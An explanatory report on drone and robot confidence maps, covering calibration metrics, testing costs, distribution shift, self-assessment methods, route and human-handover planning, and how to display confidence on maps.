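Suppose engineers fly the survey drone through each of its 100 cells five times. Over pasture, where the map shows 95% confidence, the controller completes 372 of 400 legs, or 93%. In the ravine, where the map shows 40%, it completes 55 of 100. A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed success rate on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated map lie on the diagonal. The pasture point is 2 percentage points below the diagonal, and the ravine point is 15 above it.

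The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of legs used to measure each. Here it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 points. Most maps contain many values, so engineers first sort the cells into bins, such as 80–90%. The choice of bins affects the result, especially with few test flights.

A low ECE doesn't show that failures happen in the places marked as weak. The usual measure of that is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen completed leg had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed leg, with ties counting half. On the original survey map, 76 of the 84 expected successes are over pasture and 12 of the 16 expected failures are in the ravine, which gives an AUC of 0.83. The AUC can't reach 1, because the four pasture failures come from conditions the map doesn't show.

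The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so it misses errors that shift the whole map up or down. Here are three maps of the same survey area, with the Brier score from the previous section (lower is better) and the legs completed by an operator who compares each colour with her own 80%:

| Map | Pasture | Ravine | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Legs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 40% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 92 |
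| Uniform | 84% | 84% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 84 |
| Pessimistic | 60% | 5% | 35 points | 0.83 | 0.21 | 80 |

The uniform map passes on ECE and the pessimistic map matches the best map on AUC, but neither helps her much. The Brier score penalises both faults, though it doesn't show which one a map has.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply calibration measures to robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions directly into motor commands. They mainly score the robot's confidence before its first action, which is close to a pre-mission report. One of their measures, negative log-likelihood, is useful when failure means a crash because it penalizes confident failures much more heavily. A failed leg marked 99% likely to succeed gets a penalty of 4.6, while one marked 60% gets 0.9. They also found that averaging the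 confidence over several wordings of the same instruction consistently reduced calibration error, though they tested this only in simulation.

### Right on average and wrong in each valley

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration constrains confidence only on average. A map can therefore pass a calibration test as a whole and still be wrong in every region. For example, a survey area might have an east valley and a west valley of 50 cells each, with the map showing 85% confidence in 25 cells of each valley and 70% in the other 25. Rock in the west valley disturbs the drone's compass, but the model behind the map doesn't include the compass.

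| Shown on the map | True rate, east | True rate, west | True rate, both valleys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 70% | 85% | 55% | 70% |

The reliability diagram for the whole area is perfect and its ECE is zero, but the confidence shown for every cell is wrong by 10 or 15 points. An operator who completes 80% of legs by hand will give the controller the cells marked 85% and fly the rest herself, for an expected 82.5 successes. With accurate information, she would give the controller the whole east valley and fly the whole west valley herself, for an expected 85 successes.

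A separate reliability diagram for each valley would show the problem. On average the map is 12.5 points too pessimistic in the east and 12.5 points too optimistic in the west. Engineers have to decide in advance how to divide the flights for testing, such as by valley, vegetation or time of day, and every division leaves fewer flights in each group.

### The cost of testing a single cell

The finest possible division is one cell. Suppose the map shows 90% there and engineers want to know whether the true rate is only 80%. They might accept a 5% risk of rejecting the 90% when it is right, and ask for an 80% chance of rejecting it when the true rate is 80%. The number of flights they need is approximately

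n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error risks. The square roots measure how much the result of a single flight varies at each success rate. With 86 flights, engineers would reject the map's 90% figure if fewer than 72 succeeded, or if more than 82 did, which would mean the map was too pessimistic.

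Testing a hundred cells would take about 8,600 flights, or nearly 290 hours of flying at two minutes per flight. Even then, if every cell's true rate were 90%, the test would wrongly reject about five of them.

Robotics researchers rarely run this many real trials. They typically use 20 to 30 to compare controllers for robot arms and hands, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). When the success rate is near 90%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 6 with a hundred, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

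Engineers can save test flights by checking only for errors that would change whether the operator or the controller flies. If a ravine cell is marked 40%, the operator needs to know whether the controller's true success rate might be as high as her own 80%. Detecting a gap that wide takes only about a dozen flights, so engineers could test all twenty ravine cells with about 240. For a cell she plans to hand over, 20 successes in 20 flights would be enough, since *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for that result, which is above her 80%. But a controller that completes 95% of its legs has only a 36% chance of completing all 20.

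Getting more information out of each flight can also reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that pairing real trials with simulated ones reduces the number of real trials by up to a quarter when the two agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. In one sequential test, a method that lets engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, scoring how far the robot got instead of only whether it succeeded cut the number of trials by about 45%. A reduction of that size would still leave more than 4,700 flights for the hundred cells.

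Pooling saves far more. If all 80 pasture cells have the same success rate, engineers can spread 86 flights over them and test the whole pasture at once. A second batch of 86 would cover the ravine, for a total of 172 instead of 8,600. (The exact numbers depend on the rates that engineers want to tell apart.)

The saving depends on the cells being alike. Suppose power lines cross four pasture cells and cut the controller's success there to 20%, while the other 76 stay at 95%. The average for the pasture falls only to about 91%, and a test of 86 flights would miss the change more than half the time. Engineers also need to spread the flights over many cells, because 86 flights through one ravine cell reveal little about the other 19. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of different objects matters more than the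 number of trials.

Flights on the same day also share the same weather. If engineers make all their pasture flights in one afternoon, they will observe a rate near 99% in calm air or 79% in gusts, and will probably reject the map's figure of 95% even though it is correct.

### Where the training data run out

Where engineers can't make test flights, the map depends on a model's own confidence, which is least reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, flying over snow is a shift for a controller trained in summer, and also for the model that predicts the controller's success.

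*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the classic study, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty as conditions moved away from the training data. For images, it applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence by a single factor to match its success rate on held-out data, worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given images that weren't digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

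Engineers then tried using an ensemble's disagreement as a warning. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues had several networks estimate how likely an expert driver was to follow a proposed path. Wide disagreement marked the scene as unfamiliar, and the car could choose the path with the best worst-case rating or ask a human driver for guidance. They claimed success for only some distribution shifts.

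Newer networks still have this problem. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. On average, the networks were right 84% of the time on clear images, 34% at the middle of five cloud levels, and 15% at the highest. Their confidence fell much less, so almost all of them became overconfident. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the average ECE at the middle cloud level was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

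They also set aside the 10% of images each network was least confident about, much as an operator might take over the lowest-rated legs. This improved accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption became severe, because the networks were as confident about many of their mistakes as about their correct answers. The networks only classified images, and the cloud was synthetic, so the figures won't carry over directly to a drone.

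Tests on natural shifts are somewhat more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new locations, populations and medical scanners. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, and models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. A map tuned for unknown terrain might therefore become less accurate over the pasture where the drone mostly works.

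Lehmann and colleagues found much less benefit from ensembles, probably in part because their five ensemble members shared one frozen network and differed only in a small final layer. Separately trained networks can disagree more, so engineers who use disagreement to colour a map should find out how much the members have in common.

Good calibration on familiar data is also a weak predictor of calibration under shift, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe shift, correcting a model's confidence after training can leave it worse calibrated than no correction. Even a good reliability diagram from pasture flights is therefore poor evidence of calibration over the quarry. Engineers can mark the quarry's cells as untested instead of giving them a percentage.

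### Assessing a robot's self-assessment

A robot can also estimate how far to trust its own forecast. One method builds on assumption-alignment tracking, which Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. Designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making software, for example that the camera image is undistorted, and write a check for each. The robot compares the current check results with those from earlier runs, and uses the most similar earlier results to adjust its plan's estimate of the time or effort remaining.

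Suppose a robot has 120 seconds to reach its charger and has used 40. Its planner expects the rest of the trip to take 60 seconds if every assumption holds. The robot has 80 seconds left, so it will arrive in time if the rest of the trip takes no more than 80/60 = 1.33 times as long as planned. If that was true in seven of the ten most similar past cases, the forecast is a 70% chance of success.

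Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second model, which estimates whether the forecast of success or failure is correct. It uses four pieces of information:

- how closely the present case resembles the training cases;
- how far the forecast is from 50%;
- the cost so far (such as time used) as a share of the predicted total;
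- the share of the task already complete.

They tested it on a simulated robot looking for its charger and on a real Sawyer robot arm arranging blocks:

| Method | AUC, navigation | ECE, navigation | AUC, robot arm | ECE, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original forecast with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

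The second model needs its own training data, so the fairest comparison is with the original forecast given the same extra data. On the arm, the second model had lower calibration error and higher AUC. In navigation, it again had lower calibration error, but the original forecast with the extra data had higher AUC. However, the original forecast's AUC measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the second model's measures how well it separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. If calibration is the only problem, a simple correction such as Platt calibration may be enough. It fits an S-shaped curve to the original forecasts, and it also brought the navigation calibration error down to 0.7%.

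A pre-mission map could use only the first two of this method's four pieces of information, because the cost so far and the completed share are both zero everywhere before take-off. In navigation, models with two of the four pieces had AUCs between 0.675 and 0.881, depending on the pair. Even so, a second layer on the map could show where the forecast itself deserves less trust.

### How a good map goes stale

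A map that is accurate when engineers finish it can be wrong by take-off. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper about military vision systems, lists changes that can mislead a model in the field: weather, terrain, new cameras or camera angles, and enemy camouflage. For the survey drone, a worn propeller or a dirty lens could lower its success rate everywhere. *Physical AI* notes that a robot also becomes a different system for testing purposes if engineers change how often its controller issues commands or how much past data it uses. A map should therefore record the software version, the equipment and the range of weather that it covers.

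An operator can detect some changes by counting failures. If the map is right about the pasture, three or more failures in the first ten legs will happen only about 1% of the time, so if she sees that many, she has good reason to stop relying on the map. But she has to wait for three failures, which is unacceptable if each one is a crash.

### Reassessment during the task

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) presents a method of checking for signs of change before the task fails. A wheeled robot continually compares its actual position with its predicted position, and recalculates its confidence only when the two differ too much.

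1. Before the task, the robot simulates the drive ten times, stores its predicted position for every second, and reports an outcome assessment to the supervisor.
2. During the task, it calculates a surprise index once a second. This is the total probability of all positions less likely than the one it observes, so 1 means entirely expected and 0 means extremely surprising. If it expected to be at 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2, and finds itself at 23, the index is 0.13. At 26 metres it is 0.003. The robot does this for each of its three coordinates and takes the lowest value.
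3. If the index is below a threshold that the designer has set, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, including any obstacles its camera has found.
4. It calculates a new outcome assessment, reports it to the supervisor, and replaces the old predictions with the new ones.

With accurate advance information, the index averaged 0.88 in simulation and 0.91 on a real robot. Rough ground that the robot did not know about lowered it to 0.16 in simulation, but the sandbags used as rough ground in the real test lowered it only to 0.60. An unexpected obstacle across the path lowered it to 0.08 in simulation and 0.26 on the real robot. A threshold chosen in simulation may therefore miss changes in the field.

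The threshold is a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Conlon and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1 in simulation. As the threshold rose, the robot reassessed itself more often, so its error fell (a correlation of −0.75) and its computing time grew (0.86). They measured error against an assessment recalculated at every step, not against how often the robot reached its goal. The result therefore shows that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but not that either predicts success accurately.

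Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, and each full reassessment took 46.17 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 460 metres before the new report arrived. Engineers could shorten the wait by preparing maps for several wind speeds in advance, switching between them, and running new simulations only for conditions that none of the maps covers.

The robot can detect changes only in the variables it monitors. Dirt on the survey drone's lens would ruin the photographs without moving the drone off course, so an index based on position would stay high. A reassessment also gives one value for the rest of the task rather than a new colour for every cell, so cells off the planned route keep their old colours.

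For the human part of the study, the first author supervised the robot in ten demonstration runs. Each time, a cardboard box blocked a route that the robot couldn't leave without help. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box with a game controller and handed back control. When the robot then reported "very good confidence", he let it continue to the goal. The sequence worked, but there was no comparison group, and a supervisor with a live video feed might have taken over just as well after seeing the robot stopped in front of the box.

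## How does a planner use the map to choose routes and handovers?

Before a mission, a planner can use a confidence map to choose the vehicle's route and decide who controls it on each leg. The survey drone has to visit every cell, and a failed leg loses only one set of photographs, so its planner can add up the expected successes. On a delivery, one crash ends the trip, so the planner needs to know the probability that the vehicle will get through every cell on the route.

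### From cells to routes

If failures in different cells are independent, the chance of completing a route is the product of its cell values. A direct route of ten cells at 0.97 has a chance of 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, and a detour of sixteen cells at 0.99 has a chance of 0.99¹⁶ = 0.85, so the detour is safer. Software can find the safest route with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm if it gives each cell a length of −ln(value), because logarithms turn the product into a sum. The direct route then has a length of 0.30 and the detour 0.16.

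*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) uses this product in a design for guiding a relief convoy through earthquake damage. The design's map stores a mean and a variance for each cell's chance of success, so the route's chance also has a mean and a variance. If each of the ten cells has a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors in these estimates are unrelated, the route's chance has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. But estimates from one simulator may all be too high or all be too low. If the true value is equally likely to be 0.95 in every cell or 0.99 in every cell, each cell still has the same mean and standard deviation, but the route's chance is either 0.60 or 0.90.

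Weather that affects many cells at once, like the easterly wind over the ridge cells, can also change which route is safer. Suppose the controller never fails in clear air but fails in 30% of cells in fog, and fog comes one day in ten. Each cell's average success rate is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. But the chance of completing the direct route is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.90, which is better than the detour's 0.85 (assuming that fog doesn't affect the detour). A planner who checks the weather first can take the direct route on clear days and the detour in fog, which raises the chance to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985.

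Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. If failures were independent, sending a second drone along the direct route would raise the chance of at least one arrival from 74% to 93%. If fog is the only cause of failure, the second drone raises that chance only from 90.3% to 90.6%, because both drones usually fail on the same days.

### When to give a leg to the human

The planner can choose who controls each leg by comparing expected costs. Let p be the controller's chance of failure, h the human's, F the cost of a failure and M the extra cost of manual control, such as the operator's time. The controller's expected cost is pF and the human's is hF + M. The human should therefore take the leg when

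p − h > M / F

With a failure cost of 100 and a manual cost of 2, the human should take over when the controller's failure probability is more than 0.02 above her own. Here are four hypothetical legs:

| Leg | Controller's failure rate | Human's failure rate | Cost with controller | Cost with human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | 2.5 | Controller |
| Orchard | 3% | 0.5% | 3 | 2.5 | Human |
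| Gorge | 3% | 2% | 3 | 4 | Controller |
| Power line | 10% | 15% | 10 | 17 | Controller |

A confidence map doesn't show how often the human fails, so the planner has to get that rate from somewhere else. The orchard and the gorge have the same colour on the map, but only the orchard should go to the human. The power line has the worst colour but should stay with the controller, because the human does even worse there. For the survey drone, the human's failure rate came from the operator's 80% success rate. Comparing that success rate with each cell's colour applies the same rule, with no penalty for manual control.

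Measuring the operator's failure rate takes many flights when failures are rare. With the same error risks as in the test of a single cell, engineers would need roughly 300 legs to tell an operator who fails 0.5% of the time from one who fails 2%. Her failure rate also varies with the conditions. In the fog example, the controller fails in 30% of cells, so she should take over only if she fails in fewer than 28%. She may fail more often than that if she is flying by the same fogged camera.

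The simple rule also ignores the penalty for switching control. On the orchard leg, manual control saves 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If each handover adds 5, for example because the operator needs time to understand the situation, switching is worthwhile only for more than ten such legs in a row. A planner should therefore assign whole stretches rather than switch control every time the map changes colour.

The rule needs another correction when a crash ends the trip, because the crash also removes the expected cost of the rest of the trip, V. The crash then adds only F − V to the total, and the threshold becomes M / (F − V). With V at 20, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 2/80 = 0.025.

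Choosing the route and the handovers together also helps. If every cell on the direct route is like the orchard, the expected cost is about 26 with the controller and about 24 with the human. On the detour, the expected cost with the controller is about 15, not counting the extra travel time. A planner who fixed the direct route first would miss the option with the lowest expected cost.

### Robots that plan around their own weaknesses

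*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for a robot that learns where its vision is likely to fail. The planner's map is a network of places joined by edges, such as stretches of corridor. Each edge has an expected travel time and a chance of success, and the planner chooses the route with the lowest expected cost, including recovery from failures.

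The robot estimates the chance of failure from its camera images. One neural network, trained with a depth camera as the reference, marks parts of the image where the robot is likely to misjudge distance, such as a surface without texture. Two more networks then predict whether these errors will make the robot crash or get stuck. Rabiee and colleagues trained these two on records of earlier drives, including moments when an operator had to intervene. The planner uses a warning only if both networks support it.

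Each time the robot travels along an edge, the planner updates its belief about that edge using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

new belief = camera estimate + old belief − initial belief

If the planner starts with a 1% chance of failure and the camera estimate is 70%, the planner's belief rises to 70% after the first pass and 99.8% after a second pass with the same estimate. The formula treats the second estimate as independent evidence, but both estimates may contain the same error because they come from the same camera viewing the same wall.

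In a new building, every edge starts with the same low chance of failure, so a map printed before the first drive would be all green. The map would become useful only as the robot saw more of the building.

Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each edge, which has to fail somewhere before it learns to avoid the place. They used a simulated car and a real wheeled robot, both in places that had not appeared in the training data:

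| Test | Tasks | Completed by their planner | Completed by the failure-counting planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated streets | 100 | 97 | 83 |
| Indoor maze | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The advantage appears in all three tests, but completing 11 out of 11 maze tasks leaves the robot's true completion rate uncertain. A robot with a true rate of 76% would still complete all 11 about 5% of the time. In simulation, the networks correctly predicted just over 70% of both kinds of failure. Most of their errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

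People still have to decide how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose one edge takes 60 seconds and fails 2% of the time, while a detour takes 100 seconds and never fails. The planner will choose the riskier edge if people count a failure as a delay of less than 40 / 0.02 = 2,000 seconds, and the detour if they count it as more. A human may have to rescue the robot when it gets stuck, but this planner doesn't assign parts of the route to the human in advance. Rabiee and colleagues describe an earlier planner by Basich and colleagues that chooses both the path and a level of autonomy for each segment. That planner needs a hand-picked list of features that might cause failures.

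Other systems use estimates of competence to steer the robot from moment to moment. One planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) rejects paths near parts of the camera image where its vision model is weak. If no safe path remains, the robot backs up and turns away instead of asking for help. The robot in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) collects training data by seeking out situations where the networks in its ensemble make different predictions. Once deployed, it avoids situations where its predictions are uncertain for any reason.

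### Mission landscapes and self-doubt

A probabilistic mission landscape colours each place by the chance that a drone there would obey a set of rules, such as staying out of a no-fly zone. The rules can come from public regulations, the operator or a large language model (*Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2025). The calculation can account for errors in the terrain map only if someone supplies data on how large those errors might be. Without a model of how accurately the drone flies, the result is closer to a world-belief map than a confidence map.

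*Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization* (2024) describes how to use these landscapes before departure. The software first checks whether the planned mission meets the rules. If it doesn't, the software identifies the settings responsible and looks for better ones, such as another departure time or type of drone.

*The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) adds "self-doubt", a learned estimate of how far the drone will stray from its intended position, given its speed, heading and controller settings. For each point, the software averages the chance of obeying the rules over all the places where the drone might really be.

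In a hypothetical example, a drone plans to pass 20 centimetres from an obstacle, and the rule requires at least 10. At low speed, the drone's position error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so it has a 98% chance of obeying the rule. At high speed, the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, and the chance falls to 69%. The colour on the map changes because the drone flies less accurately at high speed, even though the terrain and the rule are the same.

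The route planner then minimises the sum, over all points on the route, of

−α × ln(chance of obeying the rules) + β × travel time

The first term is the logarithmic length from the route arithmetic above, multiplied by a weight α. Raising α makes the route more cautious, and raising β makes it faster.

Kohaut and colleagues tested the system on a very small quadcopter flying between two landing pads. Coloured blocks marked areas to avoid, to keep a distance from, or to cross slowly. They made 45 flights with self-doubt and 45 with an earlier planner that used the same rules and terrain map but no self-doubt. Each set had 15 flights at each of three speeds. The quadcopter crashed 11 times with the earlier planner, all at the highest speed, and never with self-doubt. The difference is large, but 15 flights without a crash at that speed are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 18%.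 The test also used only one small course.

At the middle speed, the earlier planner took a riskier route but completed every flight. Kohaut and colleagues note that lowering α could make their planner take that risk too. Someone therefore has to choose the weights as well as write the rules, and may have to adjust the weights for each new source of model uncertainty. A finer grid would also put more points on the same route, giving the rules more weight relative to travel time unless someone lowered α.

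The trials by Rabiee and by Kohaut tested the estimate and how the software used it. No operator in either trial had to read a map, decide whether to believe it, or override the controller because of it.

### Search drones that ask for help

In Bush and Wang's design, the operator sets a limit on the risk for each part of the mission, and the software may prompt her to intervene if the risk exceeds it. When Bush and Wang published the design, they had implemented only the part that sends scout drones to uncertain areas. A risk limit alone also covers only half of the handover rule, because it would have her take over at the power line, where she fails more often than the controller.

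Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose a similar arrangement for drones looking for people in a river. The vision model gives each possible sighting a confidence score, and a separate check estimates whether the model is reliable in the current conditions. The drone then follows one of three rules:

- If the score reaches the detection threshold and the model seems reliable, the drone starts tracking the person and notifies the operator.
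- If the score reaches the threshold but the model seems unreliable, the drone asks the operator for permission to start tracking.
- If the score falls between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its current task.

In their example, a drone gives a sighting a score of 0.43, which is above the detection threshold of 0.40, so it would normally start tracking. But there is snow on the ground and the training images contained too little snow, so the drone first refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more images.

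When several drones send questions at once, Abraham and colleagues propose ranking the questions and letting the other drones act on their own best estimates until the operator is free. Planners could use a confidence map to estimate this workload in advance. If each of twenty ravine legs has a 30% chance of prompting a question, the operator should expect about six questions there and may not have time to supervise a second drone. Abraham and colleagues have not tested their rules or set the thresholds by experiment.

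High confidence can also be a reason to involve the operator. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system in which a human has to approve every suspected target. When a drone has high confidence in a detection, it waits for the operator's decision. When its confidence is lower, it scans the area again and sends an alert that she can ignore if she is busy. If the new scan doesn't raise its confidence enough, the drone dismisses the detection. The operator sets both thresholds and can set them differently for easy and difficult areas. She therefore decides in advance how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed victims.

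*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone swarm that uses a large language model to judge clues such as a hat in a lake. A drone may do nothing, change its own plan, ask the swarm for help or leave the decision to an operator. Some requests are unrelated to low confidence, such as those for permission to enter prohibited airspace.

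The software converts the language model's ratings of high, medium and low into fixed values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which are not measured success rates. In one example, the model gave opposite answers when asked twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one.

### Forecasts for pilots and maps for drivers

Pilots already use a forecast of where and when equipment will be dependable. A GPS receiver can check its position by comparing signals from several satellites, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. This requires five satellites in view, or four and a barometric altimeter, according to a page from a chapter of the EAA, an American pilots' association. Satellites follow known orbits, so software can predict whether enough will be in view when the aircraft reaches each point on its route.

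*GPS RAIM Prediction Service* (Hansen, Parmet and colleagues, 2010) describes a service for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that predicts where and when a receiver's protection level will exceed the alert limit. The protection level is the guaranteed limit on the receiver's position error, and the alert limit is the largest error the flight can tolerate. According to the FAA's *Getting Started with RAIM SAPT*, users can view predicted outages for their equipment on a grid, and flight-planning software can check a route automatically. The service is for information only and does not file a flight plan.

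On routes where the rules require it, a pilot who relies on GPS alone has to confirm before departure that RAIM will be available. If it won't be, the pilot should delay, cancel or reroute the flight. Pilots whose receivers use correction signals from ground stations normally don't need to make this check within the area those signals cover. The RAIM forecast covers only whether the receiver can check its position, not how well the autopilot or the pilot will fly. It is easier to make than a forecast for a neural network, whose failures don't follow a schedule.

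General Motors (GM) provides a simpler map for Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system. The map shows the roads where the system is available, but not how well it performs on each one. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, which covers models from 2021 and 2022, says these roads must be separated from oncoming traffic. The car uses satellite positioning and map data to locate itself, and a camera to detect lane markings.

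In February 2024, GM (2024) announced that the network had grown to over 600,000 miles in the United States and Canada, though its version for investors put the total at about 750,000. By April 2026, GM reported that customers had driven a billion miles hands-free. That figure doesn't show how often drivers had to take over.

Drivers have to check that a road is compatible with Super Cruise, but GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* tells them to pay attention at all times, even when the system is on. On a marked road, they may take their hands off the wheel but still have to be ready to steer if the system fails.

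## How should confidence be drawn on a map, and what do readers get wrong?

General Motors' map only has to show where Super Cruise is available, but a confidence map has to show finer differences. Its designer must choose how many colours to use, where to set the boundaries between them, and whether to show how sure the engineers are of each value. These choices can change who flies a leg even when the underlying numbers stay the same.

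Suppose engineers draw a more detailed map of the survey drone's ten-by-ten grid. The ravine fills the two left-hand columns, where the controller completes 40% of its legs. Next to it is a block of scattered trees, two cells wide and eight high, where the controller completes 87%. The other 64 cells are open pasture, at 97%. (The 80 cells outside the ravine still average 95%.)

### Continuous colour or a few classes

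With continuous colour, every value has its own shade. If the scale runs from white at 0% to dark blue at 100%, the trees and the open pasture are only a tenth of the scale apart, and an operator may not notice the difference. Starting the scale at 80% puts them half the scale apart, but it also makes every cell below 80% look the same. That doesn't matter to an operator who would fly all those cells by hand, but it does to an engineer who wants to know whether the controller's success rate in the ravine has risen from 40% to 70%.

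Classes are easier to match to a legend than continuous shading, but they distort differences. If green begins at 90%, cells at 89% and 91% get different colours, while cells at 91% and 99% get the same one. In experiments with grey elevation maps, people who saw continuous shading and people who saw classes differed in their decisions, confidence and the time they took.

Suppose the drone map has three classes: green for 90% or more, amber for 60% to 90%, and red for anything lower. The pasture is green, the trees are amber and the ravine is red. If the designer lowers the green boundary from 0.90 to 0.85, the trees turn green too and amber disappears from the map, although the controller flies no better among the trees than before. The table shows how many legs two different operators can expect to complete if they hand over the green cells and fly the rest by hand:

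| Green begins at | Green cells | Amber cells | Red cells | Operator who completes 80% by hand | Operator who completes 90% by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

The lower boundary suits the first operator, because the controller outperforms her among the trees. The higher boundary suits the second operator. The best boundary is the operator's success rate minus an allowance for the cost of manual control, so a round number will match it only by chance. At the costs used for the handover rule, the allowance is 2 percentage points, so the first operator's boundary should be 78%.

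On a delivery, where one crash ends the trip, the lower boundary of 0.85 for green can hide a serious risk. The controller has a 78% chance of crossing eight pasture cells in a row but only a 33% chance of crossing eight cells of scattered trees, and the map shows both routes entirely in green.

Cells near a boundary can also change colour by chance. If engineers estimate each cell from 100 simulated runs, a cell with a true rate of 87% has about a 23% chance of scoring 90% or more. With the boundary at 90%, about four of the sixteen tree cells would turn green, and the operator might think she had found a safe gap in the trees.

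### Dark colours and empty cells

Readers tend to assume that a darker colour means more of whatever the map shows. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues compared maps of wildfire risk with verbal descriptions of the same risk. Participants underestimated the danger when the map used transparency to show risk levels. Matzen's *Transparent Risks Revisited* used the same evacuation task in three follow-up experiments and found evidence that this "dark-is-more" bias influenced participants' decisions.

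If a confidence map uses dark colours for high confidence, an operator who is used to hazard maps may misread them as danger. Labels that name an action, such as "controller flies" and "fly by hand", make this mistake less likely than "high" and "low" do. The confidence classes should differ in lightness as well as hue, since some colour-blind operators can't tell red from green.

Cells without data, such as the quarry, are easy to misread. If left white, the quarry looks like the safest place on the map when dark means danger, and like certain failure when dark means confidence. Colouring it by the networks' average prediction of 70% would make it look as well tested as anywhere else. A designer can avoid these misreadings by using a mark that isn't on the colour scale, such as a cross labelled "no test flights".

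Counts can help in cells with little data. For displays in software that helps people recognise targets, Gardony et al. recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10" over percentages, especially for people less comfortable with numbers. On a confidence map, counts of real flights, such as "2 of 5", would also show the operator how few flights each figure is based on.

### One layer or two

A designer can combine expected performance and uncertainty in a single colour, for example by subtracting one standard deviation from each cell's average. The pasture in the ensemble example then gets 94%, the ravine 39% and the quarry 49%. This is cautious, but it makes the quarry, which needs test flights, look much like the ravine, which needs a human pilot.

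Keeping the two quantities apart is harder on a map than on an ordinary chart. *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, a thesis chapter on uncertainty maps, points out that many familiar statistical displays can't be used on a map. An error bar needs its own axis, but both axes of a map already show location. *CSE442 Uncertainty*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, therefore advises designers to pick a visual feature the map isn't already using. They can then lay the uncertainty over the data or show it in a separate panel.

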